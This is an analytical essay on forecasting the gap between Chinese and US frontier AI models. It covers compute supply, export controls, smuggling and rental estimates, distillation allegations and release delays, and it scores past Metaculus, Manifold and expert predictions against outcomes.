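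According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, and one suggested even this might be "highly optimistic". Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese by then, and pointed to China's rise in electric cars. But he said China would need better chips, wider use of AI by businesses and more willingness to take risks in research.

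eWeek drew on reporting by the South China Morning Post, so these are second-hand accounts of remarks at a public event. The speakers also had an interest in persuading Beijing and their own employers that they needed more chips. And the odds concern who will lead, which is a different question from how large the lag will be. A forecaster could accept the 20% and still expect Chinese models to stay only three months behind.

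Lin's range is plausible for single models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 16 times as high, and for xAI's Grok 4 about 120 times as high, though it labels both US figures speculative. Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking on the ECI, which is about two months of progress at the recent pace. Models trained with a hundredfold difference in computing power can evidently differ very little in measured ability, so forecasters cannot infer the lag from a ratio of chips.

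At the national level the ratio is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The gap in spending is similar. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites a Capital Group estimate that large US technology companies will invest $791 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $118 billion. The US figure is 6.7 times the Chinese one, down from 7.5 times in 2025.

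These national figures are consistent with Lin's comparison, which was between laboratories. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading laboratories. If so, a country's stock of chips is a poor guide to how much computing power one company can use for one model.

A forecast based on chips alone would have been far too pessimistic about Chinese models, which have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, Chinese supply would take a little over two years to reach the present American level if it started from one seventh of that level, and five years if it started from one hundredth.

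### Where the chips come from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains as a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Two analysts writing for ChinaTalk, one starting from supply and the other from demand, each estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. They did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the second analyst warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

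Domestic production is the easiest part to estimate, because Huawei publishes its plans and researchers can take its chips apart. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will be equivalent to 23 million H100s. The Ascend 950, Huawei's latest chip, has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

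The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese factories will make enough of it in 2026 for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. About half of Huawei's chips will use slower memory instead, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

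Comparisons of chip specifications may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because its less mature software gets less work out of each chip. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them and to accept higher costs when they can't. Practitioners at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The delivery company Meituan makes a more optimistic claim, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, forecasts that treat Nvidia chips as indispensable are too pessimistic.

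Individual sites are easier to check than national totals, because satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from images of the cooling equipment, that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is the largest data centre in the world.

Estimates of smuggling involve far more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which cover the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court. In the largest case, US prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

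The authors then guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 300,000 were 80% of the total, the total would be 375,000, and if they were 10%, it would be three million. The authors narrowed this range by combining it with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The result was a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China at the time.

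More smuggling than expected would mean that Chinese laboratories have more chips than forecasters think but use them less efficiently. If they needed those extra chips to reach their present scores, a crackdown on smuggling would slow them more than the official figures suggest.

Forecasters know least about rented capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely. Epoch AI leaves such chips out of its smuggling estimate because renting them was generally legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies publish no figures on these rentals, and its author knew of none that they give to the US government. A forecaster who counts only the chips inside China will therefore underestimate what Chinese laboratories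 can train.

### How export controls enter the forecast

Export controls are a reason to forecast slower Chinese progress, but they take time to work. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok describes how DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the first US controls of October 2022. Washington restricted those chips too a year later, but DeepSeek kept the ones it had. Mok takes R1 as evidence of this delay rather than of the controls failing. DeepSeek itself reported a fourfold disadvantage in computing power.

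A forecast for the next few months should therefore depend mostly on the chips Chinese companies already own. A forecast for 2028 depends much more on whether Chinese factories can make enough memory, and on what the US and Chinese governments decide in the meantime.

Those decisions can outweigh years of domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The US government approved H200 sales in late 2025, but eWeek reported that Beijing had urged some companies to pause their purchases. A forecast that counted approved sales as deliveries could have overestimated Chinese supply.

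The controls on overseas capacity have also tightened in stages. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says that from 31 May 2026 Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed US licences to buy advanced chips. They could still rent them until the US rule of 19 November restricted that too. Since rentals seem to have been important to Alibaba and ByteDance, the November rule could slow Chinese training more than earlier controls did, but no one outside the companies knows how much capacity they are losing.

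### The follower's advantage

Chinese models trail by months, rather than the years a comparison of chips would suggest, partly because following is easier than leading. A leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower can read published research, see which products customers want and concentrate on an approach that it knows will work. For example, OpenAI had already shown with o1 that long reasoning was worth the effort, and R1 followed four months later.

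Developers who are behind can also use public benchmarks as targets. Sometime between August and October 2025, Chinese laboratories began to gain faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index, and they were still doing so in July 2026. scaling01 found the same result after correcting for the fact that scores are harder to raise near the top of the scale. However, the catch-up did not appear on the ECI. Chinese developers may have concentrated on the kinds of tasks that Artificial Analysis tests, which would explain the difference between the two indexes, but it could also be due to chance because there are few models to compare.

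Distillation is the most disputed part of the advantage. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training data. The claim remains contested. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

Even if the numbers are right, they measure only how much the laboratories collected, not how much it helped. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. That is a small fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but it could matter a lot in post-training, where a small number of good examples can have a large effect. A laboratory can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which requires even less copied text. Taboga regards both the effectiveness and the cost of distillation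 as unresolved.

Weakness at hacking would be indirect evidence that a model was distilled from US models, since US companies block many hacking requests. scaling01 saw this weakness in GLM-5.2, which only matched Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, although Z.ai's own coding scores put it close to Opus 4.8. CAISI's tests did not confirm the weakness, so the apparent weakness may be due as much to Z.ai's generous coding scores as to distillation.

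There is also a theoretical reason to think that imitation works less well on long tasks. Suppose a model has a probability ε of making a serious mistake at each step, the task has T steps, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through without a mistake is (1 − ε)^T, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a model that gets 99% of its steps right still goes wrong on most of the tasks.

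That arithmetic applies to any model, but imitation can make the problem worse. A stronger model's good answers contain few examples of how to recover from the imitating model's typical mistakes. After one mistake, the imitating model may be in a situation its training did not cover, where another mistake is more likely.

Short tests can hide the difference between a teacher model and its student. If the teacher errs on 0.5% of steps and the student on 1%, the teacher completes a five-step task 98% of the time and the student 95%, which would look like a near tie on most benchmarks. On a 100-step task, the rates fall to 61% and 37%. A forecast based on short tests would put the student much too close to the teacher.

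The argument's weak point is its assumption that every mistake is fatal. If the student notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its failure rate over 100 steps falls from 63% to about 10%. Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1, also lets a model practise on situations its own mistakes have created. Kimi K3's results are mixed evidence for the argument. It came second on Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks, but on average it got only about halfway through the simulated network attack.

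The follower's advantage should shrink as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. This is a good reason to distrust the projection that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027, which assumes that Moonshot can keep up a follower's speed until it takes the lead.

### What laboratories release and when

Forecasts use the dates and scores of released models, so they also depend on how long each company waits before releasing one. eWeek reported that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned at AGI-Next that the gap between US and Chinese models might actually be widening because US companies had many unreleased models. Mythos Preview showed that such models exist, but outsiders can mostly only guess how good they are and how long companies hold them back.

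If US companies always waited two months before releasing a model, the true lag would be two months longer than the public one, and the trend would look the same. A change in the waiting time distorts the trend. Suppose the best US models gain 14 points a year internally, and the delay before release grows from one month to four over a year. The public frontier then advances by only nine months of progress, or 10.5 points. A Chinese laboratory that gains 12 points and releases its models at once would seem to have caught up by 1.5 points, though it had actually fallen 2 points further behind.

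scaling01 thought that something like this was the most likely explanation for Kimi K3's apparent catch-up. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing models with hacking and weapons-related abilities was uncertain, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training already. Both came out in early September 2026, about seven weeks after Kimi K3. That fits the explanation, though it does not prove that either model was ready in July.

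Holding models back may also slow Chinese laboratories later, because they cannot distil a model they cannot use. The public gap would then look smallest shortly before a big American release, and Chinese companies could start learning from the new model only after that release.

Chinese laboratories also have reasons to delay releases. Recorded Future judged that China's rules for AI services probably delay public products but are unlikely to slow frontier research. The Asia Society notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although laboratory heads said they had felt no government pressure to close their models. If Beijing did restrict exports, foreign observers would see fewer strong Chinese models and could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

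### How the errors combine

A forward-looking lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the follower's speed, so errors in the two multiply. Suppose two forecasters estimate when Chinese models will match a US model that is about 10 points ahead on the ECI. The first believes that the gap is 8 points and that Chinese models gain 16 points a year, which gives six months. The second believes that the gap is 12 points and the speed is 8 points a year, which gives 18 months.

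Their estimates of the gap differ by 4 points, slightly less than the width of the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score, so neither is being careless. Scaling01's projections include both speeds. Z.ai's trend rises by 16.2 points a year, while the national line predicts a match for Mythos Preview's score by March 2027, which requires a rise of only about 8.5 points a year from Kimi K3's estimated score.

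The two forecasters' answers would be three months apart if they disagreed only about the gap, and six months apart if they disagreed only about the speed. Disagreeing about both puts them 12 months apart rather than nine, because a slower follower takes longer to gain each extra point.

The errors are also unlikely to cancel out, since one cause can affect both numbers. Models tuned to public benchmarks look closer to the frontier than they are, and if the tuning has increased over time, they also seem to be improving faster than they are. Growing American delays have the same two effects. If a forecaster overlooks either trend, both errors will make the predicted date too early.

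Forecasters can just as easily be too pessimistic by counting an input twice. The Chinese trend already reflects years of export controls, as well as the smuggling, rentals and distillation that partly offset them. Someone who extends that trend and then lowers the forecast because of the chip shortage counts the shortage twice, since the scores already reflect it. An adjustment is justified only when conditions change. The November 2026 limit on rentals is such a change, because no model in the July trend lines had to do without the capacity it restricts.

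## How accurate the forecasts have been

Most predictions about Chinese laboratories lack a probability or a deadline, so few can be scored. Several of those that can come from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the chance of future events into one community forecast. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* On the same day, Metaculus opened *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), for which forecasters predict a date. In January 2024, Metaculus added *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) and *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), which is about the computers used for such a model.

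State of AI, an annual report on the industry, grades its predictions a year after making them. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists two predictions that are relevant to Chinese laboratories and specific enough to check.

| Source and date | Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| dschwarz and will_aldred, 30 May 2023 | "Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?" | 83% | Yes, 28 May 2024 |
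| Metaculus, 30 May 2023 | Date when a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 2.1 × 10^24 operations, about 10% of GPT-4's | 3 July 2024 (middle half of the forecast: 29 February to 5 November) | 28 May 2024 |
| Metaculus, 11 January 2024 | "Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?" | 81% | Yes, 15 February 2024 |
| Metaculus, 11 January 2024 | If a Chinese firm trains a frontier model before 2025, one will have used US cloud computing | 15% | No |
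| State of AI, after o1's announcement in September 2024 | An open-source alternative to o1 surpasses it on a range of reasoning benchmarks | Yes, no probability given | Yes, by very small margins (R1, January 2025) |
| State of AI, 2025 | "A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard" | Yes, no probability given | Apparently no |

Six predictions are too few to establish anyone's skill, and they are not a random sample, because the people who wrote the Metaculus questions already thought a Chinese frontier laboratory was worth asking about. The four questions also overlap so much that they are closer to one or two independent tests, and only 14 people answered the question about the date.

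### The Brier score of the 81% forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

(p − o)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecast of 81% for a frontier Chinese model scores (0.81 − 1)², or 0.036. The 83% forecast scores 0.029 and the 15% forecast 0.023, so all three look excellent.

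One good score is weak evidence of accuracy, however. A forecaster whose 81% predictions come true 81% of the time would score 0.036 whenever the event happens and 0.656 whenever it does not, for an average of 0.154.

Metaculus also gave the community a "baseline score" of only 2.0 on this question, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than a coin toss. The score is low mostly because Metaculus averages it over a question's whole scheduled life, and this question was open for only 35 of 1,085 days. A steady forecast of 81% scores about 70 points before this averaging, and 35/1,085 of 70 is just over 2.

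The same arithmetic suggests that forecasters were confident about the laboratory question for most of the year, so the 83% was probably not a late correction by people who could already see the answer coming. Metaculus gave the forecast a baseline score of 25.5 over 364 of 946 scheduled days, which implies that the community's forecast averaged about 79% during the year.

### What counted as "frontier"

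A bigger problem is that "frontier" in the model question, which the forecasters were confident about, must have meant something much looser than "the most capable". When Metaculus resolved the question as "yes" in February 2024, the best Chinese model was still weaker than GPT-4, which was 11 months old. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until that May, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States.

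The date question set a loose threshold, a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Metaculus resolved it on the same day as the laboratory question, which suggests that the two shared a definition, though the model question may have used another. Because the threshold measures computing power rather than performance, a laboratory could pass it with a mediocre model. This kind of threshold also goes out of date quickly. By Epoch's rough estimate, training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 240 times as much computing power as the threshold required.

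On a strict reading, the 81% forecast would be on track to score 0.656, about 18 times worse. The original deadline was 31 December 2026. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5.

The Metaculus forecasters presumably read the criteria and judged them well, but their success is not evidence that people foresaw Chinese models matching American ones.

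The cloud question has a different weakness, because it concerned something companies have reason to hide. Metaculus could resolve it only on what was public at the start of 2025, more than a year before the Carnegie Endowment published its findings on the chips that Alibaba and ByteDance rented in Southeast Asia. Whether those rentals count as US cloud computing depends on who ran the data centres. But when evidence emerges this slowly, questions tend to resolve "no" by default, and forecasters who give low probabilities look better than they should.

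A related Metaculus question, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), will close at the end of 2026. It also covers whether a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips, which the community gave a 71% probability in October 2024. If Meituan's claim about training on Chinese chips is true, the answer could well be "yes" under a loose definition of "frontier", though it would be "no" under a strict one.

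Some forecasters avoid having to define "frontier" by asking about a specific benchmark score. *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* is a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It would resolve to yes only if a Chinese model scored above 25.2% on FrontierMath in 2025 and Epoch AI confirmed the result. Traders gave this a 23% chance in July of that year. A strong model could still fail to count if Epoch did not test it in time.

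### Leaderboard predictions

State of AI based its leaderboard prediction partly on how little separated R1 from o1. In DeepSeek's paper, R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition; 97.3% to 96.4% on MATH-500; and 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where R1's lead amounted to one or two of the 500 problems. These small leads were enough to fulfil the earlier prediction about an open-source alternative to o1, but it would be fairer to call the result a tie.

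The leaderboard prediction is stricter. It comes true only if a Chinese laboratory reaches first place on a broad ranking, such as Arena's overall ranking or the Artificial Analysis Index, and stays there through routine updates. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding does not count because it covers only one category.

K3 still came close to first place. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives the Artificial Analysis scores at K3's launch in July 2026 as 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for K3 and 56 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had come out 37 days earlier and GPT-5.6 Sol a week earlier. If Moonshot had released the same model in early June, it would have ranked first, at least for a few days.

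In October, when State of AI was due to grade the prediction, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked Moonshot's new model fourth with 55 points. By late November the model was 18 points behind Fable 5.2, partly because the method had changed. A forecast about first place can go from nearly right to badly wrong within months, because the Chinese laboratory has to beat every American company and any of them can retake the lead with one release.

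Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had found a 2.7% gap between US and Chinese models. This figure was a poor guide to whether an overtake was imminent. A small gap suggests that it is, but doesn't account for what the leaders are about to release.

State of AI also lists a prediction that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough", but no one can score it without a definition of "significant".

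### Expert statements about the lag

*Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that second place in AI might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow. The author gave the whole passage a 65% probability. When a reader asked which claim this referred to, the author split the passage into three claims at 90%, 90% and 80%, which give a combined probability of about 65% if they are independent.

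The predicted lag of a year or two for Chinese models was too long. The actual lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and peaked at 14 months. The prediction that the lag would grow had no deadline, so it could still come true, but by Epoch's measure the lag shrank after May 2024.

By mid-2026 the usual estimate was much closer to the measured average. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* describes a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind, a view that GLM-5.2 had already undermined. After Kimi K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, rejected the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

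On the ECI, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind at its launch, so the old consensus overestimated the lag by roughly one to three months, while Fedasiuk's "caught up" underestimated it by four or five months. On the Artificial Analysis Index, the lag was only about a month and a half, and Fedasiuk was much closer than the consensus.

Later evidence counted against his claim. By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis ranking. That same month, the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. In November, Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

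Tom's Hardware reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but that figure appears to cover only hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the same figure for the same model, based on a separate Epoch index of hacking ability. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the general lag.

Opinion seems to have changed more than the measurements did. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria says that the US had seemed to be pulling further ahead in the months before GLM-5.2 and K3, and that the two models showed this was an illusion. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, criticizes the opposite mistake. She observes that Chinese models trailed in evaluations throughout the past year while people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. CAISI's estimates of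 the gap moved only from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in July.

Even people who follow the benchmarks closely overrated K3 at first. scaling01 recorded several guesses at its ECI made after the first day's results. Readers of the blog expected 158 to 159, another pseudonymous analyst, Teortaxes, expected 157 to 158, and scaling01 expected 156 to 157. The preliminary score was 155.5. The readers' guess was about three points too high, equivalent to two and a half months of recent frontier progress. The score's margin of error extends up to 158.2, so some of these guesses could still prove correct when more results are available.

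### Release dates

Forecasts of release dates have been too early, at least in the two clear cases from late 2026. In July, Business Standard reported that MiniMax might release a model with 2.7 trillion parameters as soon as the third quarter. The model, M4, came out on 3 December, about two months after the quarter ended. Z.ai's overdue GLM-5.5 may not appear until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same outlet reported that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 or more.

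This is to be expected when the dates come from the companies. "As soon as" gives the earliest possible date, and a project is much more likely to finish a year late than a year early. Limits on renting chips abroad have made long delays even more likely.

### Errors about AI in general

Some of these errors may have nothing to do with China, because forecasters misjudge American AI as well. A survey that asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025, with no questions about China, gives a rough baseline. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

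| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

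The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. On Cybench, the median forecast was a gain of 27 percentage points, but the actual gain was 47. The revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure. Most respondents were early-career people who expected rapid progress, so a more typical group might have been further off.

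The respondents did worse on probabilities. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Epoch counted three of them as "yes". The median forecasts for those were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch could not settle the fourth, on persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped that category; the median forecast was 40%. The Brier scores for the three settled questions average 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. As with some forecasts about China, though, the criteria are open to dispute. OpenAI had replaced its rating system in the meantime, and AI Digest had expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous for that reason. Without that question, the average improves to 0.14.

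The baseline helps separate errors about AI progress in general from errors about China's lag behind the US. The date when Chinese models reach some level is the date when US models reach it plus the lag, so someone who underestimated everyone's progress at hacking in 2025 would have set the Chinese date too late even if they knew the lag exactly. An error in the lag is more specific to China, because a mistake about AI in general shifts both countries' dates and largely cancels out of the gap between them.

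By this standard, the clearest mistakes about China are the estimates of a one- to two-year lag, which were too pessimistic about Chinese laboratories at roughly twice the real average or more, and the claims in July 2026 that the lag had vanished, which were too optimistic. The leaderboard prediction was also too optimistic, though K3 missed by only three points, and the predicted release dates were too early by two months or more. The forecast of when a Chinese laboratory would pass the computing threshold was 36 days too late, a small error in the same direction as most of the survey's misses. A general habit of underestimating China would not produce this mix of errors, but with so few cases the pattern could easily be chance.

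### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Several forecasts made in 2026 are about when a Chinese or open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or its publicly released relative, Fable 5. Two of them come from Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for large-scale risks. In June, Jie Tang, the Z.ai co-founder who had warned in January that the gap might be widening, promised a Chinese model that would match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He was responding to Elon Musk, who had predicted the first quarter of 2027.

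| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, April 2026 | An open-source model has Mythos-level abilities | 15 December 2026 on average (90% range: 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028) |
| Jie Tang, June 2026 | A Chinese model is on a par with Mythos | Before the end of 2026 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Chinese models reach 161 on the ECI | 7 March 2027 (90% range: 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027) |
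| Sentinel, later in 2026 | A Chinese model scores at least 160 on the ECI | 73% by March 2027 (range: 65% to 80%) |
| Elon Musk, 2026 | A Chinese model reaches that level | First quarter of 2027 |

In early December none of these deadlines had passed, and it was uncertain whether a Chinese model had already met the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most likely candidate. K3 was 4.5 points short of 160 on the ECI, and scaling01's trend line for Moonshot reaches 160 around the end of November. K3.1 Pro's fourth place on the Artificial Analysis Index makes it plausible that the model reached 160. But K3 scored almost three points lower on the ECI than its Artificial Analysis result implied, so K3.1 Pro's rank is not enough to show that it did.

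Sentinel probably did not push its estimate back from December to March between its two forecasts, though one reader asked whether it had. If the chance is 50% on 15 December and rises evenly to 95% in May 2028, it reaches 59% by the end of March 2027. The chance would actually rise faster at first, which brings the figure closer to 73%. The questions also differ, since an American open-weight model would satisfy only the earlier one. Sentinel replied that the forecasts were consistent and that a shortage of chips was most likely to stop the trend.

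"Mythos-level" is open to interpretation, so Tang could claim success on one measure while a sceptic pointed to another. People worried about Mythos mainly because of its hacking ability, and a model could reach 160 on a general index without matching Mythos at hacking. In an Epoch test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. That is a serious ability, but in Barry's comparison the model is still six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

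A forecast that China will reach a fixed level can also come true while China falls further behind. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a score of 160. If a Chinese model first reached 160 at the end of March 2027, Sentinel's 73% forecast would look good, but the lag would be almost ten months, longer than the average since 2023. The US record had already reached 174 by November, about a year of progress above Sentinel's threshold.

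*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, has the Chinese government nationalise AI research. In February 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave that a 9% chance. They look right so far, since DeepSeek was still selling stakes to outside investors in October.

Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* stood at 71% in April, with 13 traders and a deadline at the end of 2026. That probability looks high. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, several times what developers usually report. The market also covers only training in China, so a run on rented chips in Malaysia would presumably not count.

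One much longer-range forecast of computing power comes from a Metaculus question that runs to 2030. In it, 24 people estimated how much more computation the largest model from a non-authoritarian country would take to train than the largest from an authoritarian one. In September 2025 their median was 2.8 × 10^25 operations, with a range up to 3.4 × 10^26. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If that is right, the median forecast would require the largest Chinese training runs to almost match the largest American ones by 2030.

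## Whether the surprising releases broke the trend

R1 and Kimi K3 both did better than many people expected. Either Chinese progress suddenly sped up, or the expectations were too low. One can tell which by comparing each model with earlier scores rather than with expectations.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

The research group AI Impacts used a simple measure in its work on discontinuous progress in the history of technology. It extends the earlier trend to the date of a new result and calculates how long that trend would have needed to make up the difference:

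size of jump = (observed score − score the earlier trend predicted) / earlier yearly rate

Suppose the trend predicted an ECI score of 154, scores had been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model scored 155.5. The model would be 1.5 points above the trend, which is about 1.3 months of progress (1.5/14 of a year). A gap that small could easily be measurement error. scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 is also 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval that starts at 153.9, just below the 154 assumed here.

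AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, and no Chinese model comes close to that. But even a one-year jump would be a major event in AI, so it is more useful to check whether a jump is larger than the measurement error.

The size of a jump depends heavily on which earlier trend it is measured against. A slow trend makes the jump look bigger because it predicts a lower score, and because the gap between the actual and predicted scores is then divided by a smaller rate to convert it into time.

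### DeepSeek R1 and the arrival of reasoning models

R1 scores 139.3 (error range 136.9 to 141.2) in Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025. The other scores in this comparison come from the same edition because Epoch refits the whole index from time to time.

One possible baseline is the rate at which American models improved before reasoning models appeared. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.1, a rise of 5.2 points a year. A Chinese model seven months behind the US in January 2025 would have matched the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and scores 130. R1 scored 9.3 points higher, equal to 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. The gap is still 1.3 years at the lower end of R1's margin of error, so R1 clearly broke the trend on this baseline.

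But OpenAI had already broken that trend four months before DeepSeek, so a forecaster still using the old rate in January 2025 would have been wrong about OpenAI first. In about five years of data, scaling01 sees only one clear change in trend, when reasoning models arrived in the third quarter of 2024, and a more debatable one with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

A fairer baseline therefore includes OpenAI's reasoning models. On Epoch's index, R1 falls between o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, and the full version of o1, from December, so it lagged by one and a half to just over four months. At the usual lag of seven months, a Chinese model would have matched o1-mini in April 2025 and o1 in July, which means R1 was between three and five and a half months early. The margin of error on R1's score equals almost four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points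 a year, so a jump of this size is hard to distinguish from noise.

R1's lag was still much shorter than earlier Chinese lags. In May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, the lag was 14 months. R1's was about as short as any Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released a month before R1, probably accounts for some of the improvement.

Later scores suggest that R1 was part of a steep upward trend. R1 scored only 2.3 points above a straight line from about 126 points in May 2024 to the 145.3 points that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored in July 2025. The line rises by that much in less than two months. The rise then stopped, and by the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which had been out for more than eight months.

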